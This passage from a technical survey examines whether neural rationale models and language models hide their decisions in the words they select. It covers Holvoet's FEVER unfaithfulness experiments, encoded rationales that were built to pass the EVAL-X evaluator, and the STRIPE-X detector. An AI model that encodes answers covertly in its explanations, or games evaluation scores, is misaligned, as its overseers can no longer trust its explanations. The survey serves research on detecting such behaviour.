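In the jointly trained model, most changes were the swapped word itself entering or leaving the rationale. In the relaxed model, over 70% of the changes affected some other word, often five or more words away. The relaxed model gives each word a value between 0 and 1. Zheng and colleagues treated any value above zero as selected, so even a tiny shift could count as a change, which may explain part of this result.

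The words that carry most of the sentiment were more stable. In the jointly trained model, adverbs made up 12.9% of the selected words but only 2.4% of the changes, whereas verbs made up 16.6% of the selected words and 30.2% of the changes. The changes were spread over many sentences, few of which were unstable under most swaps, so it is harder to find a rule behind them.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether graduate students with machine learning experience could predict the selections. After studying ten examples, the students had to tell a model's real selections, before and after a swap, from a mismatched pair. They got 45 of 80 answers right. Guessing would average 40 and reach at least 45 about 16% of the time. Eighty answers are too few to rule out that the students understood the selector slightly. Some of them gave grammar or unusual words as their reasons, and one mentioned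 "lots of guessing".

The swaps are good evidence that these selectors are hard to predict, but they don't show whether the selector or the predictor makes the decision. In Zheng and colleagues' word-counting model, the selector makes the decision, yet its selections would stay the same throughout their swap test because the test includes only swaps that leave the label unchanged. A selector that leaves the decision to the predictor could fail the test. If it can select only one word, and "superb" and "moving" are almost equally good evidence, a small change elsewhere in the review can switch its choice from one to the other.

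### Checking a claim without selecting it

The most direct evidence comes from a Delft master's thesis, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025). It uses FEVER, a collection of claims paired with Wikipedia passages. The model must decide whether the passage supports or refutes the claim. This task is useful because we know the claim is indispensable. A classifier given the full text was 92% accurate, but one trained on the passages without the claims reached only 56%, on a test set with nearly equal numbers of both labels.

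Holvoet measures unfaithfulness by giving the same rationales to two predictors:

unfaithfulness = accuracy of the model's own predictor − accuracy of an outside predictor

The outside predictor is a full-text classifier trained separately, so it can't have learned any code from the selector. If the model's own predictor does much better on the rationales, it is presumably using something in them other than the meaning of the words.

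In one experiment, Holvoet penalised the selector for choosing words from the claim. The best of these models selected 0% of the claim and reached 80% and 78% accuracy on the test set, depending on the length of the rationale. The outside predictor reached 49% accuracy from the same rationales. This shows that a selector and a predictor can learn to pass the answer between them without selecting words from the claim, but the penalty pushed them to do so.

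The more informative results come from seven models that Holvoet trained without the penalty. Each selected 10% of the text, and they differed only in their random starting point. The table gives their accuracy on the held-out validation set.

| Share of the claim selected | Own predictor | Outside predictor | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | .87 | .84 | .03 |
| 87% | .86 | .76 | .10 |
| 69% | .81 | .72 | .09 |
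| 27% | .82 | .55 | .27 |
| 16% | .78 | .49 | .29 |
| 15% | .82 | .50 | .32 |
| 2% | .85 | .49 | .36 |

Four of the seven models selected little of the claim, and the outside predictor could predict almost nothing from their rationales. Their own accuracy doesn't distinguish them from the other models. The model that selected 2% of the claim was nearly as accurate as the one that selected 87%, although its accuracy fell to .75 on the test set. When the models could select 20% of the text, only one of seven selected very little of the claim (4%). Its own predictor had an accuracy of .86, and the outside predictor had an accuracy of .49.

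The outside predictor was trained on full texts, so it might fail on fragments only because they look unfamiliar. But it reached .84 on the rationales that included most of the claim, so it can handle some fragments. When a model gets 85% right while selecting 2% of the claim, its large lead over a classifier given the whole passage is hard to explain unless the choice of words from the passage carries information about the claim to its predictor.

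Holvoet concludes that the selector has already made the prediction and encodes it in its selection, but some selections may have a milder explanation. For the claim "Harris Jayaraj is Indian", one of the penalised models selected "Harris", "Jayaraj", "Indian" and "Telugu" from the passage. Anyone who sees these words can guess what the claim was about and that the passage agrees with it. But the selector may have chosen them because they match the claim, which is closer to gathering evidence than to encoding a prediction.

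Other rationales are harder to defend. Another claim was that Papua comprised all of Indonesian New Guinea "and it was cultured". The penalised model selected "papua" six times, "guinea" twice, and "indonesia" and "indonesian", and correctly output "supports". An ordinary model's selection looks much more sensible, since it included nearly the whole claim, but that model got the answer wrong. Holvoet searched the rationales for a pattern that could encode the label but didn't find one.

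A low unfaithfulness score doesn't rule out a hidden decision either. If a selector decides because of "Iran" and passes on "disappointed", an outside predictor will probably output "negative" as well, and the score will be close to zero. For example, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations to encode a model's label by choosing words according to how strongly they are associated with that label. An independent evaluator did not flag them at any length from 10 to 100 tokens.

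Holvoet tested only one design of select-then-predict model. The effect was much weaker on MultiRC, the task of checking answers about a passage, where the largest unfaithfulness score was 0.11. Models that selected none of the question or answer still got 58% to 60% right on the validation set. The thesis has no passage-only baseline for MultiRC, so some of this accuracy could reflect an uneven split between correct and incorrect answers.

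### Patterns that exist only in the selections

FEVER is unusual because a whole part of the input is known to be necessary. Two 2025 papers look for similar problems in ordinary reviews.

Liu and colleagues' beer model gave a single full stop as its rationale. They also trained a selector with only the penalties for long or scattered selections, so it picked about 10% of each review more or less at random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. The fragments contained little evidence, since a classifier trained on full reviews got only about 58% right from them.

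They take this as a sign that selection can create a link between meaningless patterns and the label. But the predictor did much worse on new reviews, so memorisation seems a better explanation. A selector that ignores the label can favour full stops in positive reviews only by chance, and that pattern won't carry over to other reviews. The experiment does show that a predictor easily picks up on accidental patterns. In normal joint training, such a pattern could develop into a real code.

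To look for such patterns in normally trained models, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker, a second selector that picks words from a positive review to make the predictor output "negative", and vice versa. It succeeded very often on all three sets of beer reviews they tried. They conclude that the predictors had learned meaningless patterns, but the attack could also work without such patterns when a review is mixed. If someone loved how a beer looked and hated how it tasted, the attacker could select the complaint about the taste, and even a predictor that relies on the words' meaning might output "negative".

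*Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied how a selector's choices change during training. At first the selector switched among many different parts of the text. After about 100 passes through the training data, its selections changed by only about 4% from one training step to the next, or roughly two tokens per review. After that, accuracy kept rising on the training reviews, but accuracy on new reviews and agreement with human highlights did not.

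Any network changes less as its training nears the end, so a selector that has settled down isn't suspicious in itself. But the predictor then receives almost the same fragments over and over, and may learn their quirks. Consistent with this, predictors trained on hotel reviews sometimes did much worse with the words that people had marked than with the words their own selectors had picked. If a predictor relied only on meaning, the human rationales should have been at least as useful. This is good evidence of co-adaptation, meaning that the two networks have adapted specifically to each other. Co-adaptation can happen without the selector encoding the decision, though, since a predictor can also get used to a particular length or style of fragment.

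Most rationales from these models also contain much more than a single full stop. In the experiments with the attacker, when ordinary models selected about 10% of each beer review, people had also marked 69% of the selected words for appearance, 81% for aroma and 69% for palate. On hotel reviews the share was only 29% to 46%, yet the models got at least 96% of the labels right. They may have used real evidence from elsewhere in the review, since a guest who complains about the service often complains about the room too.

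### Tests on large language models

A large language model that highlights words in a text isn't trained alongside a second model, so the two can't develop a shared code. It can still decide first and choose the words afterwards. Puli and colleagues tested explanations that a language model generated for the sentiment of film reviews, and found that they met the definition of encoding. A selector that doesn't decide first can also meet that definition, so this result alone doesn't show that the decision came first.

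Ordinary faithfulness tests aren't enough to determine whether language models hide decisions in their selections. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that highlighted tokens can score well on these tests without being a good indication of which context the model used.

Other researchers look for the decision inside the model. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a language model's internal activations just before it began writing its reasoning. They conclude that such models often settle on an answer before they start writing. As with guessing a label from the mask, a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. They therefore also altered the activations, a method called steering, to see whether the answer changed.

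*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines this difficulty in two small language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It distinguishes signs of the final answer from signs of an answer the model is just about to write. It also notes that a probe's failure to find any trace of the answer before the reasoning doesn't prove that the model needed the reasoning.

Two of its controls would improve the mask experiments too. One is to shuffle the labels before training the classifier. Any remaining success must come from something other than a link between mask and label, such as one label being more common. The other is to plant a known signal and check that the classifier finds it. Without this check, a poor result could just mean that the classifier was too weak.

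### What a decisive experiment would need

The evidence of hidden decisions is so far strongest for joint training. Holvoet's ordinary runs show that joint training can produce a model that passes on information about the claim through its choice of other words, and that the random starting point can determine whether this happens. The results for FRESH give little reason to suspect more than ordinary correlations.

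Even with joint training, it is unclear whether the selector's choice of words encodes the model's decision or only gives some information about the words it left out. FEVER would allow a more direct test, using models that select words from both the claim and the passage. For example, one could pair a passage that lists Ryan Phillippe among the actors in the film *Wish Upon* with two claims, that he was in the film and that he wasn't. The relevant evidence is the same for both claims, so a selector that only gathers evidence should pick the same passage words each time.

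If it picks different ones, a researcher can mix the two rationales by taking the claim words from one and the passage words from the other:

| Claim words | Passage words selected for | Label if the predictor reads the claim | Label if the selector has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| "did star" | "did star" | supports | supports |
| "did not star" | "did not star" | refutes | refutes |
| "did star" | "did not star" | supports | refutes |
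| "did not star" | "did star" | refutes | supports |

The two explanations differ only in the last two rows, which never occur when the model runs normally. Results can vary so much between runs that the test would need many models trained without a special penalty. It would also need FRESH models for comparison, and it should include a model with a planted code to confirm that the test can detect one.

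This test doesn't need an outside predictor, which is hard to train well. Jethani and colleagues trained theirs on random selections to keep it from learning the code, but Liu and colleagues found that a predictor trained this way on beer reviews learned almost nothing useful. On average, over 80% of the words in those reviews had nothing to do with the rating, so most random selections were noise.

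Film reviews have no separate claim to swap, but researchers could make small changes, such as "Iran" to "Hawaii", and count how often the label flips even though the changed word is in neither the old rationale nor the new one. Zheng and colleagues already had a procedure for swapping words but analysed only the swaps that left the label unchanged. A dominant selector would show up in the swaps they excluded.

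## Whether evaluation scores can detect a hidden answer

Most researchers evaluate a selector by computing a score rather than by swapping claims or words to find out what it responds to. They usually give the rationales to a classifier and measure how well it predicts the labels. Whether the score can reveal a hidden answer depends mostly on what the classifier was trained on.

### Scores from a predictor that knows the code

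The accuracy of a model's own predictor can't reveal a hidden answer, because a predictor trained on the selections also learns any code they contain. Jain and colleagues used this score to compare FRESH with joint training. The word-counting model of Zheng and colleagues gives rationales such as "Slow" and "Superb acting", and it would score perfectly for agreement with its full-text classifier. Training a new predictor on the finished rationales doesn't help, because it can learn the code too.

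*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in which the researcher ranks the parts of each input by importance, removes the top-ranked ones and trains a new model on what is left. A large drop in accuracy is evidence for the ranking. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but without it the accuracy might drop only because the original model wasn't trained on inputs with missing parts.

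ROAR has known weaknesses even when no answer is hidden. If two words carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until both are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that importance scores with less information about the model can do better on ROAR, and finds that post-processing the scores without using the model often improves their ROAR results.

Retraining also lets the new model learn the label from the locations of the removed features, as *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns. If the test keeps only the rationale, a position code raises the score. If the test removes the rationale and leaves blanks, the model can infer the label from the blanks' positions, so accuracy stays high and the rationale scores poorly. ROAR can therefore detect a crude position code, but it misses subtler ones.

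Puli and colleagues prove this with an example that fits their movie reviews. Each review contains two adjectives, and half of the time the closing sentence switches which one applies to the movie. In 90% of reviews, the label agrees with the adjective that applies to the movie, and the selector passes on only that adjective.

When ROAR removes that adjective, the closing sentence and the irrelevant adjective remain, and they predict the label no better than chance. No explanation could lower accuracy further, so this one gets the best possible ROAR score. Yet the rationale never includes the closing sentence, which determined what went into it.

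Puli and colleagues prove the same for FRESH used as a score, but their version tests the unselected words. Jain and colleagues' original version, which tests the selected words, has the same problem here, because the selected adjective agrees with the label 90% of the time and no prediction from the whole review could be more accurate.

### Scores from a classifier that knows only full texts

A classifier trained only on full texts can't have learned the selector's code. But a rationale is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the output may be arbitrary, as Hase and colleagues argued about masked texts. The *ERASER* benchmark's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores have this problem when computed with such a classifier.

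*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows how far evaluation scores can be distorted. It adds a second network that detects whether a text is an ordinary review, a rationale alone, or a review with its rationale removed. Ordinary reviews go to the original classifier. The system outputs full confidence in the label for a rationale alone and zero confidence for a review without its rationale.

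For the review "I like this movie. The acting is great.", the original classifier's confidence that the review is positive falls from 0.7 to 0.4 when the highlighted words are removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The added network raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest possible value for this review. On real film reviews, average comprehensiveness rose from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME's highlights and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen ones.

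Random highlights with the added network therefore scored better than LIME without it, although adding the network didn't change the labels or highlights that users get for ordinary reviews. Such a system would have to be built deliberately, but the experiment shows that the scores can depend almost entirely on how a classifier treats fragments that no user would submit.

### EVAL-X: an evaluator trained on random selections

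Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to avoid both problems. They train a separate evaluator on inputs from which they have blanked out parts at random, tossing a coin for each word or pixel. The evaluator gets used to incomplete inputs, but the coin tosses have nothing to do with the label, so it can't learn a code. With perfect training it would output

P(label | the selected words)

for any selection. If a selector picks "The" from positive reviews and the last word from negative ones, the model's own predictor can be 95% accurate. The evaluator has met "The" equally often in both kinds of review, so it gives each label a probability of about 0.5.

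The table compares each model's own predictor with EVAL-X on the same selections. The artificial data are the first of the three datasets in which the sign of one number determines which other numbers matter.

| Data | Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| Handwritten digits | INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| Chest X-rays | L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% |
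| Artificial numbers | L2X | 67.1% | 68.4% |
| Artificial numbers | INVASE | 71.3% | 66.8% |

L2X selected a single pixel on the digits, so its drop there is as clear as this kind of result can be. On the X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, EVAL-X did little better than guessing.

INVASE's drop is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues observe that it selected much the same pixels whatever the digit, and a selection that never varies can't encode the answer. Some of the drop may come from the evaluator, which was trained on images that kept each of the 784 pixels with probability one half. Those images have about 392 pixels left and almost never fewer than 330, so much smaller selections are unfamiliar to the evaluator. It can still classify some partial images, since it reached 86.7% on selections from REAL-X, a method that trains its predictor in the same way.

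The same mismatch would affect text. Random masks leave about 72 words of a 145-word review, whereas a 10% rationale has 14 or 15. Puli and colleagues avoid this mismatch by training their evaluator on masks the selector produces, assigned to inputs at random. The evaluator is then trained on selections of the size it will score, and the random assignment ensures that the masks carry no information about the label.

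The artificial data show a different weakness. L2X left out the deciding number in about 76% of the examples, yet EVAL-X was slightly more accurate than L2X's own predictor. The numbers L2X kept were real evidence, so leaving out the deciding one barely affected EVAL-X's accuracy.

### Encoded rationales that pass

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* also built rationales specifically to pass EVAL-X. A classifier first labels the full review. For every token, the researchers have already computed a ratio from the training data:

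ratio = frequency in reviews with the predicted label / frequency in reviews with the other label

Suppose "dull" appears three times as often in negative reviews as in positive ones. Its ratio is 3 if the classifier outputs "negative" and 1/3 if it outputs "positive". The rationale consists of the review's tokens with the highest ratios. Choosing them requires the classifier's label but not its reasons, and a predictor that knows the ratios can recover that label every time.

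The classifier was 92.5% accurate on Movies. EVAL-X had the following accuracy on the encoded rationales, averaged over five evaluators:

| Tokens in the rationale | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X accuracy | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% |

The study set its own cutoff for detection, a drop of more than 10 points. By that standard, EVAL-X detects the rationales of one and five tokens but not those of ten or more. The ten-token result is close to the cutoff of 82.5%, and the evaluators varied by about five points, so some of them probably did detect the ten-token rationales. The 20-token rationales, still under 3% of an average review in this dataset, score well above the cutoff.

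This is a working example of Zheng and colleagues' disguised model. Long film reviews usually contain both praise and complaints, so the selector can nearly always find ten words that suit the label. Those words do suggest the label, so EVAL-X can predict it accurately from them, but its high accuracy doesn't show that the selector left the decision to the predictor.

A second construction exploits the evaluator's errors. Anyone with a copy of the evaluator can try the tokens of a review one by one until one produces the desired label. The researchers also tested the case without a copy, by training four imitations of the evaluator and combining their votes. With one token, the rationales passed: the real evaluator matched the true label 84.0% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the model. They failed with ten tokens, where the figures were 80.0% and 92.5%, and passed again with 50 or more.

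### Why EVAL-X can prefer an encoding rationale

Puli and colleagues call a score a weak detector of encoding if it gives its best possible value only to explanations that don't encode. A strong detector must also rank every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. They prove that ROAR and FRESH are neither, and that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one.

Here the EVAL-X score is the average log probability the evaluator assigns to the true label. It would be 0 for certain and correct predictions and −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is highest when the selected words give the same probabilities as the full text. The words then contain everything the text reveals about the label, so the selector's choice can't add any information.

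A short rationale usually can't reach that maximum, and below it the guarantee no longer applies. These are the scores for the reviews with two adjectives:

| Rationale | Encodes? | Accuracy | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adjective that applies and the closing sentence | No | 90% | −0.33 |
| Only the adjective that applies | Yes | 90% | −0.44 |
| Always the first adjective | No | 70% | −0.61 |
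| Always the closing sentence | No | 50% | −0.69 |

The second row shows how the evaluator responds to a missing closing sentence. It can't tell whether the adjective describes the movie or the day, so it gives the matching label a probability of only 0.7. That label is right 90% of the time, and the average is

0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44.

This is worse than the complete explanation but better than the other two explanations that don't encode. If the rationale is limited to one of the three items, the encoding selector gets the best EVAL-X score. Choosing selectors by EVAL-X score under a length limit can therefore favour encoding.

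Accuracy is an even worse measure, since the first two rows tie at 90%. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 lead to the same label, so accuracy doesn't reflect the evaluator's lower confidence. Puli and colleagues confirmed in simulations that EVAL-X isn't even a weak detector when it reports accuracy. The digit results and the Goodhart study both used accuracy and a ranking measure with the same flaw.

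### STRIPE-X: adding a penalty for encoding

Their own score, STRIPE-X, keeps EVAL-X and subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × (estimated encoding)

The second term measures how strongly the label depends on the selector's choice once the selected words are known. Estimating it directly would mean predicting the label with and without knowledge of the choice. Puli and colleagues turn the question round and train a second network to predict the choice:

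1. The network receives the words at certain positions and estimates how likely the selector was to choose exactly those positions.
2. It makes the same estimate again with the label as an extra input.
3. The average difference between the two estimates, measured as information, is the estimated encoding.

In the example, when a review's first adjective is "lovely", the selector chooses that word half the time. It does so in 64% of these reviews with a positive label and 17% of those with a negative label. Knowing the label therefore helps predict the selection, so the selection also reveals something about the label. The encoding term is 0.102. With α = 20, the value used in all the experiments, the score falls from −0.44 to −2.48.

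An explanation that doesn't encode receives no penalty. Puli and colleagues prove that it can't score lower than a prediction based only on how common each label is. This baseline is −0.69 when there are two equally common labels. Any score below the baseline is a sign of encoding.

They also tested the scores on images made of two colour patches and two animal pictures. The colour determines which picture counts, and the label indicates whether that picture shows a dog. Higher is better in every column.

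| What the explanation selects | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the picture that counts | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower picture | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| One colour patch or the other, depending on the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The picture that best fits the predicted label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The picture that counts, without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

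Only STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding explanations last. ROAR scores don't distinguish two of them from the complete explanation, and EVAL-X ranks the same two above an explanation that always selects the lower picture.

Under the theorem, a large enough α will push the score of any given encoding explanation below the scores of those that don't encode, but weaker encoding requires a larger α. With α = 20, an encoding term of 0.01 lowers the score by only 0.2, so an otherwise good explanation could still pass. Raising α catches weaker encoding but also magnifies errors in the estimate of that term, so explanations that don't encode can fail.

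Readers may also not want this ranking. A strong detector must rank a rationale that is always the closing sentence, and so gives no information about the label, above one that gives the adjective describing the movie. Because selecting the most informative words will nearly always encode a little, STRIPE-X makes more sense as a warning of encoding than as a way to choose the most useful explanation.

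### What STRIPE-X found in a language model's explanations

Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 reviews with two adjectives and asked the language model Llama 3 to label each one and select the words that mattered. They told it to select as few words as possible but include all the words it had looked at.

Puli and colleagues found that the explanations encoded the answer despite this instruction. On the five most common kinds of selection, the EVAL-X score was −0.497 and the estimated encoding was 0.114, which gave a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below the line at −0.69. This happened because in over 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the movie and left out the closing sentence. For "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." it selected only "hollow". When the closing sentence said instead that the adjectives were reversed, it selected only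 "resplendent".

This is good evidence that the explanations were incomplete, although the request for as few words as possible may have made Llama 3 more likely to drop the closing sentence.

Ordinary reviews would be a much harder test, because the second network has to learn when a selector chooses a particular set of positions. This is feasible with five kinds of selection, but a 728-word film review allows more than 10²¹ selections of ten words, and hardly any would occur twice in a dataset. Puli and colleagues did not test STRIPE-X on the encoded Movies rationales that had passed EVAL-X, and no other group appears to have tested it since its publication in 2024.

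### What a passing score licenses

If a rationale's own predictor does well, we can conclude only that the selection somehow conveys the label. A good EVAL-X score is also evidence that the selected words suggest the label by themselves, and so that the rationale isn't just full stops or background pixels. But it doesn't show that the selector left the weighing of praise and complaints to the predictor. A selector that did the weighing itself and then chose ten complaints would also get a good score.

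These scores are also averages. Suppose a model is 92.5% accurate, and the evaluator is equally accurate on its honest rationales but only 50% accurate, which is chance, when the rationale is a full stop or a comma. Each percentage point of reviews with such a rationale lowers the evaluator's accuracy by 0.425 points. The model could therefore hide its answer in punctuation in 23% of reviews and stay within the 10-point cutoff. A passing score is weak evidence that the particular rationale a user sees is honest.

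Anyone who wants to test explanations of a model's decisions should also train the evaluator on the model's outputs instead of the true labels.

One easy safeguard is to measure how well a rule can score without reading the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) did this for written descriptions of features, the patterns that researchers isolate in a language model's internal activity. To score a description, another language model reads it along with short excerpts in which some tokens are marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In one stored test, the excerpts that activated the feature were all 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so a rule that answered "yes" whenever the ninth (middle) token was marked was right on almost every item. Three of the four public scoring systems in the study contained a cue that a rule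 could use without reading the description.

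## Whether a different training method closes the gap

Some researchers think better training can fix select-then-predict models. They keep the selector and predictor but change what each network learns from, so that the selector can't learn to pass information to the predictor in code.

### Training the predictor on random selections

Jethani and colleagues also built a model, REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random selections, like their evaluator EVAL-X. If r is a random mask, the predictor learns to maximise

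average of log p(y | r ⊙ x)

while the selector learns to maximise

average of [log p(y | s(x) ⊙ x) − λ × (selected features)]

Here p(y | …) is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label. The predictor is never trained on the selector's choices, so it can't learn what they signal, and picking "The" from positive reviews doesn't help the selector.

On the handwritten digits, REAL-X's own predictor was 93.8% accurate and EVAL-X reached 86.7% from the same pixels, a far smaller drop than for L2X's single pixels. Jethani and colleagues also trained a control model using REAL-X's optimisation method, but they trained its two networks together. The control's own predictor was 92.8% accurate, while EVAL-X reached only 56.9% from the pixels it selected, so the separate objectives account for most of the improvement.

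The comparison somewhat favours REAL-X, since its predictor and the evaluator learn from the same kind of random masks. Even so, a gap of seven points remains. The selector probably learns to exploit the errors of the predictor it trains with, and a separately trained evaluator doesn't share those errors.

On the three artificial datasets, REAL-X also selected the control-flow feature every time, whereas L2X and INVASE often left it out. But it selected more irrelevant features, which made up 2.6% to 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.1% to 3.1% for INVASE. Its accuracy was at most 1.2 points below INVASE's.

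Two radiologists looked at 50 chest X-rays, each shown with the regions selected by four methods in random order. They ranked the methods, with ties allowed, by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by the control model at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. This is good evidence that REAL-X's selections contain what a doctor needs, but the radiologists weren't judging how the model reached its label.

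Jethani and colleagues tested REAL-X on numbers and images. Text would be harder because, as Ellinson and colleagues point out, the predictor has to cope with any subset of the input, and the number of subsets doubles with every extra word. Liu and colleagues' beer predictor learned almost nothing from random selections, which suggests that this obstacle is real.

### What an honest predictor can't prevent

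Even if the predictor knows no code, the selector still reads everything and can choose accordingly. Take the earlier example of two critics who each vote 0 or 1, where the label is the sum of their votes. A predictor trained on random selections outputs 1.5 from a single vote of 1, 0.5 from a single vote of 0, and 1 from nothing. These are the correct averages. A selector that knows both votes can use them like this:

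| Votes | What the selector passes on | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | one vote: 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | one vote: 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The selector passes on an average of half a vote per film, and the average squared error is 0.125. A selector without leakage can't get the error below 0.375 with that many votes. This one does only because it passes on no votes exactly when the critics disagree.

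Oosterhuis and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind. They used ten binary features and calculated the lowest error a leak-free selector could reach for each number of selected features. REAL-X, L2X, INVASE and a fourth method had errors below this limit, so they all leaked.

Ellinson and colleagues nevertheless list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage. The two papers use "leakage" differently. Ellinson and colleagues are concerned with models that drop a deciding feature because its absence serves as a signal, and REAL-X doesn't do this. For Oosterhuis and colleagues, a selector leaks if any unselected value affects its choice.

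REAL-X supports the claim that the predictor used the selected words only as evidence in their own right. It constrains the selector's choice of words but doesn't explain that choice, because the selector is still an opaque network.

### Which network adapts to which

FRESH separates the networks in the other direction. A full-text classifier scores the words, and a new predictor then learns from the selections, so the predictor can't influence which words are selected.

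| Training | Does the selector adapt to the predictor? | Does the predictor learn from the selections? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Yes | Yes |
| FRESH | No | Yes |
| REAL-X | Yes | No |

FRESH's predictor can still learn accidental patterns in the selections. REAL-X's predictor doesn't use them, but its selector learns which words will lead this predictor to the right label. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) uses neither method and still trains its selector and predictor together on one combined loss.

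Holvoet also keeps joint training but adds a cost when the model's own predictor and an outside one disagree about a rationale:

unfaithfulness loss = average of (own predictor's output − outside predictor's output)²

The outside predictor doesn't change during training, so if the selector used "papua papua guinea" to signal "supports", the two outputs would differ and the loss would rise.

On the FEVER claims, average unfaithfulness fell from 0.21 to 0.08 when the models selected 10% of the text, and from 0.11 to 0.03 when they selected 20%. Some of this improvement is expected, because training minimised nearly the same quantity that the score measures. The share of the claim that the models selected is better evidence, since the new loss does not specifically reward selecting the claim. Models trained with this loss selected 60% to 98% of the claim, whereas ordinary models selected 2%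 to 94%.

However, the new loss didn't improve the best run. Among the models that selected 10% of the text, the ordinary model with the highest validation accuracy had an unfaithfulness of 0.03, compared with 0.12 for the most accurate model trained with the new loss. The loss seems to make very bad runs rarer without making every run more faithful. Neither the loss nor the unfaithfulness score can detect a selector that bases its decision on "Iran" but passes along "disappointed".

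### Replacing the blanks with random values

Hide&Seek, a model by Ellinson and colleagues, instead removes the signal by filling the gaps with random values, so the predictor can't easily tell which features the selector left out. In their ice cream example, where a blank temperature had come to mean "warm", the predictor would receive the temperature of a random day instead. That might be 12°C, which would make the prediction wrong, so the selector has to pass on the real temperature.

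To make training easier, the selector gives each feature a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives a mixture:

m × (real value) + (1 − m) × (random value)

Ellinson and colleagues show that leakage is impossible in an idealised version of their model, where every m is exactly 0 or 1 and the random values fit the selected ones. The model they trained meets neither condition, because it mixes values and draws each replacement separately. The evidence about leakage in that model is therefore experimental.

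On artificial data, Hide&Seek selected the deciding number every time in the median run, and more than 99% of the time when the numbers were strongly correlated. Training and testing took about 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and over an hour for INVASE. On real credit card records with artificial labels, where only some features mattered for each customer, the median share of irrelevant features in Hide&Seek's selections was between 28% and 39%.

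This repair also weakens the original guarantee. Hide&Seek counts a feature as selected only if its mask value is above 0.5. A feature with a mask value of 0.4 is therefore missing from the explanation, although 40% of its real value still reaches the predictor.

Text would cause a further problem. If random words replaced everything except "acting is superb", a network could easily learn to detect the one coherent phrase, which would again reveal which positions the selector had chosen. A language model could generate more natural replacements, but it would probably complete "acting is superb" with more praise.

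### An adversary that reads the leftover words

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* tries to prevent codes by checking what the selector leaves behind. It adds a third network, the complement predictor, which reads only the unselected words and learns to predict the label from them. The selector then pays an extra cost if this network does too well:

extra cost = max(L − L_c + m, 0)

L is the ordinary predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's loss, and m is a margin the researcher chooses. Suppose m is 0.3 and L is 0.2. If L_c is 0.25, the penalty is 0.25, and it falls to zero only once L_c reaches 0.5.

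A selector that signals the label by picking the first or last word leaves nearly all the real evidence behind. The complement predictor can use that evidence to predict the label, which raises the selector's loss. The paper proves that if there is a short selection that contains enough evidence for the label and leaves too little behind, it achieves the lowest possible loss.

The paper combines this adversary with a selector that receives a label predicted from the full text, which in effect builds in the early decision that critics worry about. The predicted label was meant to help the selector find evidence for the right label, but the paper acknowledges that it also makes encoding easier. The table gives accuracy on beer reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance, from which the models selected eight words on average.

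| Model | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Ordinary joint training with the adversary | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector that receives a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Selector that receives a predicted label, with the adversary | 85.3% | 73.6% |

A classifier with the full text reached 87.1%. The selector that received a predicted label almost matched this with eight words but did not select nearly all of the evidence, as expected if it encoded the label. For one negative review of a beer that looked like "swamp water", a model of this kind selected ". looks", "no" and "no". The version with the adversary selected far more informative text: "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

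The adversary was only partly effective, though. A classifier can get 73.6% right from the leftover words, compared with 51.3% from no words at all, so the leftover words still contain a lot of evidence. People who saw only the leftover words thought they had too little information to decide in 54% of cases, up from 43.5% with ordinary joint training.

The theorem also can't rule out the cue that Zheng and colleagues describe, one or two opening words added to a complete rationale, because the rationale still suffices for the label, the leftover words still reveal little, and the cue adds at most a few words. But if the predictor has all the evidence, it can predict the label as well as the selector can, so training no longer rewards a cue. Training rewards a cue again when the evidence doesn't fit within the length limit, as happens with most long reviews.

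### An adversary that selects words

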